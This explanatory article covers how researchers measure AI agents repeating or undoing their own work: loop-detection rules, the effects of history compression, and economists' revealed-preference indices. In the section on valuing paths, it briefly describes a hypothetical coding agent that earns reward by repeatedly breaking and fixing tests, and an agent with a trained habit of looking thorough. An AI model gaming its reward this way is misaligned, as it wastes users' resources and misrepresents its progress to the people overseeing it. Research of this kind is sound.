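# Measures of plan thrashing and self-undoing in AI agents' trajectories

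## What is measured when an agent undoes its own work?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in steps. At each step it calls a tool, such as a program that edits files or runs tests, reads the result and chooses its next action. On long tasks, an agent may run the same search twice, undo an edit it made ten steps earlier, or begin one part of the job and never return to it. Thrashing is the usual word for repeated switching between plans or versions with little or no net progress.

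Several research groups published ways of counting how often an agent undoes its own work in 2025 and 2026. The counts are fairly easy to produce but much harder to interpret. A high count could mean that the agent has no stable preference among results, which would be worrying in a system that works unsupervised. But an agent can also produce a high count by exploring, recovering from an error, forgetting what it did, or choosing with some randomness.

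### The record of a run

Every count is based on the trajectory, which Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines as the complete record of one attempt at a task, including the model's outputs, reasoning, tool calls and their results. The guide distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the attempt ends. If an agent writes that it has booked a flight, that sentence is part of the trajectory, and the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation. A grader that looks only at outcomes will miss undone work, because an agent can reach a good final state by a roundabout path.

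The harness, sometimes called a scaffold, is the software that runs the model's tool calls and decides how much of the history the model sees. On its own, a model answers one prompt and stops, and it has no memory between calls, as Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains. So at step 40, the agent remembers only what the harness shows it of the earlier steps. A count of reversals therefore describes the model and harness together, and the same model may behave quite differently in another harness.

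Here is a short made-up run. A shop's software crashes whenever a customer opens an empty basket, and the agent's task is to stop the crash. It has read the bug report and the file `pricing.py`. Then:

1. It edits `pricing.py`, adding a line that returns a total of zero for an empty basket.
2. It runs the tests. One of them, a test of discounts, fails.
3. It restores `pricing.py` to the original text, and the tool prints the restored file.
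4. It adds the same line again, and the run ends.

The environment state is the condition of the world the agent acts on, which here is the contents of the files. After step 3, the environment state is the same as it was at the start. The information state is what the agent has available to know, and it has changed because the agent has seen a test fail.

The distinction comes from the mathematics of decisions under partial knowledge. Hauskrecht (2011), in *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, considers a decision-maker who cannot see the true state of the world and has to act on observations, such as a physician who sees symptoms and test results but never the disease itself. The complete information state at time *t* consists of the decision-maker's initial beliefs plus the whole history of observations *o* and actions *a*:

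(*o*₀, *a*₀, *o*₁, *a*₁, …, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ)

Each step adds an action and an observation to this list and nothing is ever removed, so the complete information state cannot recur even when the environment state does. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (Abichandani, Chong and colleagues, 2026) applies the same model to language-model agents, which also never observe the environment state directly and act on the interaction history instead. On this view, the agent that looks at the original file after step 3 faces a different choice from the one it faced at the beginning, even though every byte on the disk is the same.

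Harnesses often trim the history, so an agent may be working from much less than all of it. And a longer history does not always carry more knowledge. Hauskrecht also defines a "sufficient" information state, a summary that keeps everything in the history that helps predict the hidden state and the next observation. If an agent runs a perfectly reliable test twice on the same code, the history gets longer but the sufficient summary may not change. If an agent "learned something" before it reversed course, this summary should have changed.

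### Four families of measure

The published measures fall into four families, which read different parts of the trajectory.

Measures of *repeated actions* identify calls that appear more than once in an agent's list of tool calls. Studies differ on what makes a repetition unproductive. *DeLoop* (2026), for instance, counts a repeated call as a loop only if it returns the same observation as before.

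Measures of *returns to an earlier state* detect when an environment state repeats one from earlier in the trajectory. *TIDE* (2026) computes a hash of each state, a short fingerprint that is quick to compare, and checks it against the hashes of earlier states.

Measures of *reverted or churned edits* use successive versions of whatever the agent is changing, usually code, to identify work that it later removed or redid. One signal in *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) is the number of code elements that disappear and later reappear.

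Measures of *abandoned subgoals* identify goals that the agent left unfinished and did not return to. These goals come from the agent's stated plan or from a list of intermediate goals that the researchers drew up.

The families of measures can give very different results for the same four steps, as the basket run shows. The agent makes the same call at step 4 as at step 1, so there is one repeated action. A state matcher finds two returns, to the original file at step 3 and to the edited file at step 4. It finds a third if it also counts the test run, which left the files unchanged. The agent added a line, removed it and added it again, so churn is three changed lines for a net change of one. Whether the agent abandoned a subgoal is a matter of judgment, because it depends on whether the agent had set out to fix the failing discount test.

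None of this appears in the outcome, because the final file is identical to the one an agent would have left after making the edit once and stopping.

### Rival causes of the same reversal

Why did the agent take the line out and put it back? At least four kinds of explanation fit.

**Relevant new information** can lead an agent to undo its own work. The failed test at step 2 gave the agent a reason to suspect its edit, so it removed the edit. The printout at step 3 then showed that the discount code never uses the new line, which the agent had overlooked. The failure must have come from somewhere else, so the agent restored the edit. It wanted a working shop throughout and changed its mind twice about how to get one. Some reversals are deliberate experiments. A programmer can take a change out purely to find out more, just as Hauskrecht's physician can order a test for that reason before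 committing to a treatment.

The cause may be **forgotten information or a tool failure**. A model can take in only so much text at once, so harnesses for long tasks shorten the history. A guide from Anthropic covers compaction, which replaces older history with a summary, and the clearing of old tool results. Suppose the harness removed steps 1 and 2 from the context just after the agent restored the file. The agent then sees a bug report and an unfixed file, and it does what it did the first time.

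Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, studied the extreme case. They repeatedly asked models to fix bugs while showing them only the current file, and the models frequently ended up adding and removing the same changes in an endless cycle. If the model's choice involves no randomness, each file depends only on the one before it, so once a file recurs, everything that followed it the first time must follow again. It is less clear what started the cycle. The missing history kept it going, but the model also had to judge that each version needed repair, and it often made that judgement about code that had no bugs. This could be described as forgetting, as mistaken belief, or as the model preferring each version to the other.

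Tools can mislead even an agent that remembers everything. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) describes a gap between what a model intends and what the harness does. A model may try to replace one occurrence of a function call while the harness silently replaces all of them, or the harness may shorten a long output and cut out the failed test that the model needed to see. In the basket run, perhaps the agent meant to add the new line to one function, but the edit tool added it to two, and the second copy broke the discounts. Restoring the file and retrying the edit would then be an ordinary attempt at recovery.

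**Randomness in choice.** A language model produces probabilities, and the software usually draws from them. Hugging Face's glossary defines an agent's policy as the probability of each possible action in a given situation. Suppose that whenever the basket agent acts on the file, it picks the edited version with probability 0.7 and the original with probability 0.3, whatever has happened so far. The sequence edited, original, edited then has probability 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.147, or about one run in seven. The agent's probabilities stay the same throughout, and it returns to the original only because the software sometimes draws the less likely option.

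Developers can reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature, but even a temperature of zero does not quite remove it. Abichandani and colleagues point out that floating-point rounding and hardware differences can still make an agent act differently when given the same history. Small differences in tool outputs add to this variation, because each one changes the history that all later choices depend on.

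**Changed or cyclic preferences.** Finally, the agent may actually have preferred the edited file, then the original, then the edited file again, with no new information. Perhaps it notices the crash when it looks at the original and the untidy extra line when it looks at the edited version, so it always prefers the version it doesn't have. With three or more versions, its preferences can also be cyclic, meaning that it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and no ranking fits its choices. The term "preference instability" covers both unexplained switches and cycles.

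All four possible causes produce the same four steps, and therefore the same score on every measure above. They can also occur together, as when a harness drops part of the history and a random draw also contributes to the reversal. The causes call for largely different remedies, so a developer who misdiagnosed the problem could spend a long time improving the wrong component. A better memory helps an agent that forgets, and clearer feedback from the edit tool helps one that the tool misled. Neither would do much for an agent that does not consistently favour any one result.

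### Paying to travel in a circle

Undoing work has many innocent explanations, but people still look for preferences in records of edits and tool calls because of an old argument about how inconsistent preferences harm the person who has them. The version best known in writing about AI involves driving between cities. It comes from a talk that Steve Omohundro, who ran a company working on self-improving AI, gave in San Francisco on 9 September 2007.

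Omohundro's *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007) describes someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. This person drives from Palo Alto to San Francisco, on to Berkeley and then back to Palo Alto, "wasting time and energy with no benefit to himself". If each leg costs $20, he ends up where he started, $60 poorer. Each leg looked like an improvement when he chose it, so nothing stops him from repeating the loop. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript of a March 2008 talk, moves the example to Memphis, New York and Chicago and calls circular preference the simplest form of vulnerability, meaning a way of losing resources for nothing in return.

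Many readers know the taxi version of this story from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, which credits Omohundro and uses Berkeley, San Francisco and San Jose. Yudkowsky says the traveller has followed a "dominated strategy", meaning that some other strategy does strictly better. In this case, staying at home and keeping the fare would. The traveller could rank the cities in any order and avoid the loss, as long as the ranking was consistent.

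The basket agent resembles the traveller, with versions of a file in place of cities and computing time in place of fares. It used three edits to get the effect of one. An agent with cyclic preferences would spend resources going in circles, so this behaviour is a reason to suspect cyclic preferences, but it doesn't establish them, as one of Omohundro's own examples shows. In the 2007 talk he describes a male bird that attacked its reflection in a car bumper for hours, and came back to do so every day for a month. He presents this as a weakness in the bird's preferences, but by his own account the bird took the reflection for a rival. A bird that wants rivals out of its territory and believes there is one in the bumper has consistent preferences and a false belief.

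The driving example has a similar weakness. *Consistencies as meta preferences* gives the counterexample of a person who lives in Berkeley, works in San Francisco and likes to spend weekends in San Jose. That person travels around the same three cities for years and pays for every trip, but isn't irrational, because what they want depends on the time of day and the day of the week. A log of their taxi rides would not show this. Similarly, an agent can rationally want the original file while it investigates a failure and the edited file when it hands in the work.

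Omohundro's argument still holds in these cases, because it assumes circular preferences and works out the losses they would cause. An observer starts from the agent's behaviour and has to infer its preferences. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* argues that an actor's coherence depends on the preferences and beliefs it actually has, not on whether an outsider can make sense of its behaviour. A low count of undone actions is therefore no more conclusive than a high one. An agent that makes one clean edit and stops may still have circular preferences among options that did not come up in the task.

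## When does a reversal contradict stable preferences?

A single return to an earlier state can prove that an agent did not act on stable preferences, but only under strict conditions. Suppose the agent always knows the exact state of its environment, actions are deterministic, every step has the same positive cost, and the agent cares only about its final state and the total cost of reaching it. Then an optimal path never visits a state twice.

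### Cutting out the cycle

A path through the states *s*₀, *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ is worth *V*(*s*ₙ) − *nc* to the agent, where *V* is the value the agent places on the final state. If the states after steps *i* and *j* are the same, with *i* < *j*, then deleting steps *i* + 1 to *j* leaves a path that still ends at *s*ₙ, because the later actions begin from the same state as before. The shorter path is worth (*j* − *i*)*c* more, so the original path was not the best one open to the agent. In the basket run, the file after step 4 matches the file after step 1, so deleting steps 2 to 4 leaves the same final file after one step instead of four.

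The same result follows from looking ahead. Let *W*(*s*) be the most the agent can still get from state *s*, after subtracting *c* for each remaining step. If moving from A to B is optimal, then *W*(A) = *W*(B) − *c*. So *W* rises by *c* with every optimal step, and an agent that takes only optimal steps cannot return to a state it has left.

Traffic engineers rely on this result. The textbook *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) assumes that drivers take shortest paths and therefore do not drive in circles, which makes the search for routes much faster. Researchers in automated planning use a similar idea to remove needless steps, which planning programs often produce. *Improving Plan Execution Flexibility using Block-Substitution* (2024) describes one method that looks for "inverse operators", pairs of actions in which the second undoes the first, and removes them if the plan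 still works without them.

The traffic textbook also includes an exercise to name a case in which drivers do use a cyclic path. One answer is a driver circling the block to look for parking. Passing the same corner three times is sensible because a space may have opened up since the last pass.

### Sensible reasons to go back

When actions can fail by chance, an agent with stable preferences may return to a state it has already visited. Suppose an agent downloads a file over a bad connection, and the download fails half the time. After a failure, the agent is back where it began, and its best option is to try again. *On Solving a Stochastic Shortest-Path Markov Decision Process as Probabilistic Inference* (2021) considers the problem of reaching a goal at the lowest expected cost when actions have uncertain results. This problem has an optimal policy that always takes the same action in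 a given state, whatever happened earlier. Taking a different action on a return visit is therefore more suspicious than the return itself.

An agent that cannot see everything may also undo a step to learn something, like a programmer who removes a change to see what happens, then restores it. The files end up as they were. Without the detour, the later actions would still work, but the programmer would not know which ones to take.

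The result also assumes that the agent places no value on the path itself. Suppose a developer trains a coding agent with a reward each time a failing test starts to pass, and no penalty when a passing test starts to fail. The agent can then earn more by repeatedly breaking and fixing a test than by finishing the job, and its preference for doing so is stable. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traces some well-known bugs in extra rewards to those not based on a "potential", a score for each state. If the extra reward for each step equals the change in that score, the extra rewards on a round trip add up to zero, ignoring any discount on later rewards.

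Revisiting a state can also be the best plan when the time a step takes depends on when the agent starts it. Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Optimal Planning in non-FIFO Time-Dependent Flow Fields*, plan routes for ocean vehicles, which cannot wait in place for a current to change. If leaving later never means arriving earlier, the best path never revisits a state, but otherwise it may. In one of their examples, crossing directly to the goal takes 5.1 seconds before the clock reaches 3.5 seconds and 1.2 seconds after that. A loop back to the starting point takes 1.6 seconds. A vehicle ready to leave at 0.5 seconds arrives soonest by looping twice and then crossing, which takes 4.4 seconds in total. What an agent wants can depend on time in the same way, as when it wants the original file during an investigation and the edited one at the end.

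Indifference is a more awkward exception. If an agent is indifferent between two versions of a file, the result still applies as long as the agent prefers to avoid unnecessary steps, because it then has no reason to swap them. *Convex duality for stochastic shortest path problems in known and unknown environments* (2022) describes how a policy can otherwise enter a zero-cost cycle and stay there forever without reaching the goal. Researchers usually rule this out by assuming some minimum cost for every step. The developer of a language-model agent pays for every step, but that doesn't mean the agent prefers fewer steps. If neither its training nor its instructions gave it that preference, it could keep swapping the two versions without acting against any of its preferences.

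Some of these exceptions disappear if the researcher describes the state more fully. If the description includes the time, the rewards collected so far or what the agent knows, the second visit is to a different state. But as the description gets more detailed, fewer cases count as returns to the same state.

### Two agents that switch about three times

An agent holds A and has 10 units of money. It prefers B to A, C to B and A to C, each strongly enough to pay 1 unit for the swap. It swaps A for B, then B for C, then C for A, and its money falls to 9, 8 and then 7 units. It now holds A again, is 3 units poorer, and is willing to repeat the same swaps. An agent with a fixed ranking could not do this, because each swap would take it to something it ranks higher. It would stop after at most two swaps with three options, and after at most *n* − 1 swaps with *n* options.

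A coding agent can make every one of these swaps on its own with its edit tool, so nobody has to offer them. *A simple toy coherence theorem*, a 2024 post by John Wentworth and David Lorell, says that the world presents choices all the time. This is the usual answer when people object that no swindler will come along to exploit a real agent's preferences.

An agent with fixed preferences and some noise might pick A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2 at each of ten choices, independently of its earlier picks. Two neighbouring choices differ if it picks A then B or B then A, which has probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. Ten choices contain nine neighbouring pairs, so the agent switches 9 × 0.32 = 2.88 times on average. It has only about an 11% chance of never switching.

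Counting switches gives these two agents almost the same score. If each switch costs 1 unit, they also lose about the same amount of money. An agent whose preferences do change, choosing A five times and then B five times, switches only once, so it looks steadier than the noisy agent, whose preferences never changed.

The psychologist Amos Tversky observed in 1969 that people often choose differently when they face the same choice repeatedly, and he suggested defining preference in terms of probabilities. *Transitivity of preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) quotes this observation and models people who have a consistent ranking at every moment, but not always the same one. The model fit data from many of the studies that set out to find cyclic choices.

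Suppose a person ranks the options A-B-C a third of the time, B-C-A a third of the time, and C-A-B the rest of the time. A beats B in two of the three rankings, B beats C in two, and C beats A in two. The person's most frequent choices therefore form a cycle, even though their ranking changes over time and is never itself cyclic.

Noise probably doesn't explain every cycle in human choices. Alos Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) used response times along with choice frequencies to separate noise from preference, since people tend to take longer to choose between options they value almost equally. In two existing datasets, they found a substantial proportion of inconsistencies that no model with consistent rankings and noisy choices could explain. The method would be hard to apply to a language model, because its response time depends largely on how much text it writes.

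Having few or no cycles also does not prove that a consistent ranking lies behind the choices. If someone tosses a coin for each choice between A and B, B and C, and A and C, only two of the eight possible outcomes form a cycle. Rubinstein and Segal (2012) show that several random ways of choosing among three alternatives produce few cycles.

### Relevant information

With enough repeated choices, a researcher could in principle allow for noise. The strict test would then be whether an agent that returns to the same information state chooses differently more often than its noise explains. But an agent with perfect memory never returns to the same information state, so the test would never find a contradiction. Hutter (2009) similarly notes in *Feature Reinforcement Learning* that, for agents that learn, the full history is always a sufficient description of the state but not a very useful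 one.

A workable test must ignore irrelevant differences, so it needs something like Hauskrecht's sufficient summary. Hutter holds that such a summary must mainly help predict future rewards. The current board is enough in chess against an opponent who always plays the same way, and the last two positions are enough for a moving object in classical physics. In a clinical trial, the numbers of good and bad results matter but their order does not. Relevance also depends on the task. Tiny details in an image don't matter to someone driving a car, but they may show a buyer that a painting is a copy.

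*Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (2024) requires such a summary to be enough to evaluate how well the agent will do and to predict the next summary. More than one summary can qualify, as *Bellman-sufficient Information Complexity* (2026) points out, and a valid summary need not be the smallest possible. Two researchers can therefore describe the same task differently and both be correct.

For the basket agent, the summary might contain the version of the file and the probability *p* that the new line breaks the discounts. Suppose the agent assigns a loss of 10 to handing in a shop with broken discounts and a loss of 5 to handing in one that crashes on empty baskets. Keeping the line then has an expected loss of 10*p*, and removing it has a loss of 5, so the agent should keep the line whenever *p* is below 0.5. Say the failed test raises *p* to 0.6, and the agent removes the line. The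 printout then shows that the discount code never uses the line, so *p* falls to 0.05 and the agent puts the line back, with both losses unchanged. But if the printout had shown only the time of day, *p* would have stayed at 0.6, and putting the line back would have contradicted the preferences that explained its removal.

The trajectory contains none of these four numbers. The researcher has to supply them from a model of the task, which covers what might be wrong with the code, how likely each observation is in each case, and what the agent stands to lose. The agent may have a different model and reverse course for a reason that the researcher considers irrelevant. The reliability of a finding of unstable preferences therefore depends on the researcher's model.

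Harnesses that delete the history make the strict test possible again, but the test then misses obvious cases, such as the endless cycles that Wang-Lin and colleagues found. A model that sees only the current file might always change version A to B and version B to A. It would pass the strict test because it always makes the same choice in the same information state, but it would still waste steps. If each step carries a penalty, no stable ranking of the two versions would justify both changes.

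### How economists grade inconsistent choices

Economists face a similar problem with shoppers, and they have better data. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, survey the theory. It starts from a list of purchases, with the prices **p** and the quantities **x** for each one. If a shopper buys basket **x**ᵗ when basket **x**ˢ would have cost no more, the shopper reveals a preference for **x**ᵗ. The preference is strict if **x**ˢ would have cost less. The acyclicity condition, known as the generalized axiom of revealed preference or GARP, forbids any sequence of purchases in which

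**x**¹ *R* **x**² *R* … *R* **x**ᴷ and **x**ᴷ *P* **x**¹,

where *R* means "revealed preferred to" and *P* means the same strictly. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that this is the only thing to check. Purchases satisfy GARP exactly when some utility function that increases with quantity explains all of them.

Without the requirement that utility increases with quantity, a shopper who is indifferent between all baskets could buy anything and still count as consistent, as Dziewulski and colleagues note. This requirement rules out total indifference in shoppers, as the cost of a step does in agents.

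In *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (2011), Echenique, Lee and Shum found that 396 of 494 households violated GARP at least once in two years of supermarket scanner records of their food purchases. Because so many households fail this strict test, economists have several ways to measure how serious the violations are.

For example, a shopper spends 10 dollars a week on fruit. In week 1, apples cost 2 dollars and pears cost 1 dollar, and the shopper buys 5 apples. In week 2, the prices swap, and the shopper buys 2 apples and 4 pears. The second basket would have cost 8 dollars in week 1, and the first would have cost 5 dollars in week 2. Each week the shopper could have bought the other week's basket for less than they spent, so their choices violate GARP.

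Afriat's efficiency index, which *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024) calls the critical cost efficiency index, shrinks every budget by the same factor *e*, so a purchase reveals a preference over another basket only if *e* times its cost covers that basket. The index is the highest *e* at which no violations remain or, strictly, the limit that such values approach. With *e* just below 0.8, the 10 dollars spent in week 1 no longer cover the 8-dollar alternative, and the cycle disappears. The shopper therefore scores 0.8, where 1 is perfect consistency. According to *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026), the index is now the most common measure of how close choices come to perfect rationality.

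The Houtman–Maks index uses the largest set of choices that are consistent with each other, as *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare* explains. For the fruit shopper, that set contains one of the two weeks.

The money pump index of Echenique and colleagues imagines a trader who buys each basket in the week when the shopper doesn't want it, and sells it to the shopper in the other week. The trader buys the apples for 5 dollars in week 2 prices and sells them for 10, then buys the mixed basket for 8 and sells it for 10. That makes a profit of 7 dollars on the shopper's total spending of 20, so the index is 35%. For a cycle of *n* purchases, the general formula is

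MPI = Σ **p**ᵏ · (**x**ᵏ − **x**ᵏ⁺¹) / Σ **p**ᵏ · **x**ᵏ,

with the first purchase following the last.

The two price-based indices can differ widely. Afriat's index responds only to the weakest link in a cycle, which here is the 2-dollar gap in week 1, while the money pump index adds up all the gaps. Echenique and colleagues construct a cycle of three purchases for which Afriat's index shows no inefficiency, while the money pump index can be arbitrarily close to 100%. Four in five of the real households failed the strict test, but most of the failures were small. The money pump index for the households was centred around 6% of food spending, or about $12.80 a month. The researchers could not reject the hypothesis that the shoppers were rational and the recorded prices were slightly wrong.

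The number of possible cycles in a money pump calculation also grows quickly, reaching about 4.4 × 10²⁵ with 26 purchases per household. In a comment on the 2011 paper, Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues showed that computing the mean or median index is too hard to be practical for large datasets.

| Measure | What it grades | Data it needs | What a trajectory lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GARP | Whether the choices contain a cycle with a strict preference | Prices and quantities for several purchases | Prices, and the options that the agent could afford |
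| Afriat's index | The smallest uniform cut in budgets that removes every violation | The same | A budget for each choice |
| Houtman–Maks index | The largest consistent set of choices | The options at each choice, and the one taken | A list of the options not taken |
| Money pump index | The loss around a cycle, as a share of spending | Prices and quantities for every purchase in the cycle | A price for each version of the work |

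A trajectory shows how many steps and how much text the agent used to move from one version to another, but the indices need the price of having each version. It also doesn't list the alternatives, since an agent that edits a file could have made countless other edits. And the agent's edits are stages toward a single final file, unlike the baskets a shopper takes home each week.

The Houtman–Maks index comes closest to being usable, because it needs no prices. A researcher could compute it if the harness made the agent choose repeatedly from a short list of plans. Prices and budgets require a purpose-built experiment, such as the one in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023). Even with all the data, a score that shows no contradictions may mean little. Echenique and colleagues warn that GARP is a weak test when spending varies a lot relative to prices, because few of the budgets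 give shoppers a chance to contradict themselves. An agent on an easy task may also have few chances to contradict itself.

### Utilities over whole histories

A critic might say that no reversal can contradict stable preferences, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. AI Impacts discusses this objection using a creature that just twitches. If twitching in exactly that way has a utility of 1 and everything else has a utility of 0, the creature is a perfect maximiser. The same construction works for the basket agent, with a utility of 1 for the history in which it adds the line, removes it and adds it again. The objection is mathematically correct. It takes the exception for agents that value the path and extends it to every possible path.

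Wentworth and Lorell reply that coherence is about whether an agent maximises utility over a particular kind of thing, such as the final state, rather than over anything at all. They compare this to electric fields, where one can produce any field by arranging charges, but only some fields are possible in a vacuum away from the charges.

Their theorem makes this precise for an agent that knows the state, acts without chance and gets no reward before the end. Suppose that at some moment the agent could move to A or B from either of two states, and that it would choose A from one and B from the other. If the agent is optimal, the outcomes it then reaches from A and from B must have equal value. Other inconsistent choices add more equalities. If these link all the final states, the agent can be optimal only if it values every outcome equally.

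A researcher cannot detect this kind of inconsistency from a single trajectory, because the agent is in only one state at any moment. Detecting it requires knowing what the agent would have done from the other state, which takes several runs from different starting points. Steps also carry no penalty in this setting, so an agent may move from A to B and back without any loss. The theorem does not cover uncertainty about the current state, which Wentworth and Lorell say "completely destroys the proof", and language-model agents nearly always have such uncertainty.

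The theorem extends to agents that are only roughly optimal. If an agent gets within a small ε of the best possible value and chooses inconsistently between A and B, then the values of A and B differ by at most ε. An agent that keeps switching between two names for a variable may not care much about names. Knowingly switching between a working program and a broken one would be harder to explain.

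Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* disputes a different step in these arguments. Thornley says that none of the usually cited theorems states that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. If so, those theorems give no grounds for concluding that an agent with no record of pursuing dominated strategies has a utility function.

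For a coding agent, it makes sense to define utility over the final files and the number of steps, since these are what the user receives and pays for. A reversal may then contradict stable preferences over files but still fit a stable preference over paths, such as a trained habit of looking thorough. Other runs can help distinguish such a habit from a utility function written to fit a single run, which predicts nothing about the next. An agent that likes to look thorough should also undo and redo its work on tasks where the first edit passed every test.

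## What do counts of repeated actions show?

Wasted work is easiest to find in the log of an agent's calls, because a researcher can search the log for repeats without reconstructing the state of the files or inferring the agent's goal. Most of the repeats that researchers have explained happened because the agent lacked information or made poor use of what it had, and few look like a change of goal.

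### Three rules and one log

*DeLoop* compares each step with every earlier step in the run. Let *a*ₜ be the call at step *t* and *o*ₜ the observation it returns. A function κ puts each call into a standard form, so that spacing and the order of the arguments make no difference. The signature of a step is *x*ₜ = (κ(*a*ₜ), *o*ₜ), and

*s*ₜ = 1 if *x*ₜ = *x*ᵢ for some *i* < *t*, and *s*ₜ = 0 otherwise.

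A step with *s*ₜ = 1 is a "looping action". The loop rate is the percentage of runs that contain at least one, so a run with a single repeat counts as much as a run with twenty.

OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, has a stricter rule because its software must decide during a run whether to intervene. OpenHands' *Agent Stuck Detector* describes a program that flags an agent as stuck when the same action produces the same observation at least four times in a row. Two actions match only if the thoughts the agent wrote alongside them also match. Separate rules cover other patterns, such as repeatedly alternating between two actions.

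In *Probing an Embodied LLM*, Zenkri and Brock (2026) have agents try to open a lockbox, a mechanical puzzle with four moving parts that block one another. They count a loop whenever a sequence of three or more actions appears at least twice in the same attempt, regardless of what the agent observed.

Here is an invented log of an agent working on the shop's software:

| Step | Action | Observation |
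|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run the tests | 2 tests fail |
| 2 | Read the error log | Error in discounts |
| 3 | Read `pricing.py` | Original file |
| 4 | Edit `pricing.py` | Saved |
| 5 | Run the tests | 1 test fails |
| 6 | Read the error log | Error in tax |
| 7 | Read `pricing.py` | Edited file |
| 8 | Search for `tax_rate` | No matches |
| 9 | Search for `tax_rate` | No matches |

DeLoop's rule counts one looping action, the second search at step 9. Under the OpenHands rule, the agent is not stuck, because nothing happens four times. The lockbox rule does not count the second search, but it counts steps 1 to 3 and 5 to 7 as a loop. Those steps are six of the nine actions. All six are ordinary debugging, and each one gave the agent new information.

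Small details of the matching can also change the result. Suppose the agent next checks on an upload four times, with the same thought each time, and reads 10%, 40%, 70% and 95%. DeLoop's rule finds no loop because every observation is new. An older version of the OpenHands code compares the results of terminal commands only by the command and its exit code, a number that usually shows whether the command succeeded. That version would flag the agent as stuck even though the upload was nearly finished. The current OpenHands documentation describes comparing the content of the observations, which would avoid this mistake.

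### Loops after the harness shortens the history

The experiments in *DeLoop* mostly use CodeGym, a set of coding problems turned into tasks that an agent solves through a series of tool calls. In one task, the agent had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It called a tool that finds an unvisited server, got the coordinates 3,0, and later made the same call twice more with the same result. It had not marked the server as visited, so the search could only return that server again.

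Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, looped in 29.0% of runs when it could see its full history. When the harness summarised the history each time it passed 4,096 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words), the loop rate rose to 57.3%. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, it was 64.7%. Three Gemini models also looped more with summaries, even when the researchers compared the same tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro's loop rate, for example, rose from 33.1% to 61.9%. Llama-3.1-8B, however, looped in about 44% of runs with or without summaries.

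To find out why summaries increase looping, the researchers reconstructed 300 points in Qwen3-8B's runs, all after the harness had shortened the history. For each point, they made one version of the history that kept the record of the most recent completed call and its result, and another that left it out. They then sampled the model's next action eight times from each version. The model repeated the call in 3.3% of samples with the record and 48.8% without it.

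This points to lost information. The model, the task and everything in the history except the record are the same, so a change in the agent's goals cannot explain the jump. The model behaves like the basket agent whose harness deleted the record of its first edit.

A second test supports this reading, as the model mostly stopped issuing a call once it had its result. At 150 points where Qwen3-8B had looped, the researchers went back to the history from before the agent first ran the repeated call. Given that history, the model issued the call in 73.7% of samples. Adding a note that the agent had proposed the call but not run it left the rate almost unchanged, at 73.9%. Adding what the call would return lowered it to 29.0%, and adding the full record of having run the call lowered it to 16.5%.

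Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, found a similar effect in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps. At each of 590 points where the harness had summarised the history, they restored the apps to the same state twice and let the agent carry on, once with its recent history word for word and once with the summary. With the summary, the apps blocked or rejected the agent's first action more often, in about one extra case in nine. Repeated calls also increased, mostly from the second action onward. Min and colleagues did not fully separate the possible causes. The summary may have left something out or misrepresented the agent's progress, or the agent may have failed to use what the summary contained.

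AppWorld lets agents look up the same information again, so some of these repeats are a sensible way to recover it. *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Luna and MiniMax-M3 took extra steps when the harness compressed their histories, and suggests that agents often repeat actions to recover lost information. DeLoop's rule treats a repeat with the same result as adding no new information. That is true of the complete log, but if the harness has deleted the first result, the second is new to the agent.

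### Repeats with the record in view

Lost records explain most of the increase from 29.0% to 57.3%, but they cannot explain the 29.0%, because those agents still had their full history in context. Even among the runs with summaries, 25.2% included a repeat of a call that was still in the agent's context word for word. In another 32.1%, the agent repeated only calls that the harness had already summarised.

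When the researchers added a ledger of past actions to the summary, Qwen3-8B still looped in 62.7% of runs, slightly more than with the standard summary. The agent often repeats a call even when it has a record of making it.

Random choice is unlikely to explain the loops, because Qwen3-8B always took its most likely next token in these runs. Raising the temperature to 0.7 increased the loop rate to 63.3%, although low randomness may still help to keep some loops going. A record may also lose influence as more text follows it. At the 150 looping points, the model repeated the call in 4.9% of samples when the history ended just after the call first ran, compared with 16.5% when the history continued up to the loop. The agent may also not know what to do next. In the server task, it could have remembered every search and still not realised that it had to mark the server.

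Unstable preferences should show up as switching, so alternation is more relevant to them than plain repetition. An agent that makes the same call three times in a row is, if anything, too consistent. *DeLoop* also counts "argument thrash", in which an agent calls a tool with one set of arguments, then another, then the first again within three calls. This appeared in only about 3% of Qwen3-8B's tasks, and summaries barely changed that rate. It was associated with failure, but the size of the association is uncertain because there were so few cases. Switching back also doesn't always indicate unstable preferences, since an agent may return to its first search terms because it learned that the second ones were worse.

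The lockbox experiments show that looping can depend strongly on what an agent observes. Zenkri and Brock first had OpenAI's o1 direct a robot arm. The model solved the puzzle in 80% of attempts whether it received camera images or an exact description of the parts, but it took longer with the description. To test whether errors in perception were helping, they ran 210 simulated attempts with GPT-4o and sometimes told it the opposite of what an action had done. With accurate reports, GPT-4o opened the box in 23.3% of attempts. When 40% of the reports were false, it succeeded nearly three times as often, and fewer attempts contained loops.

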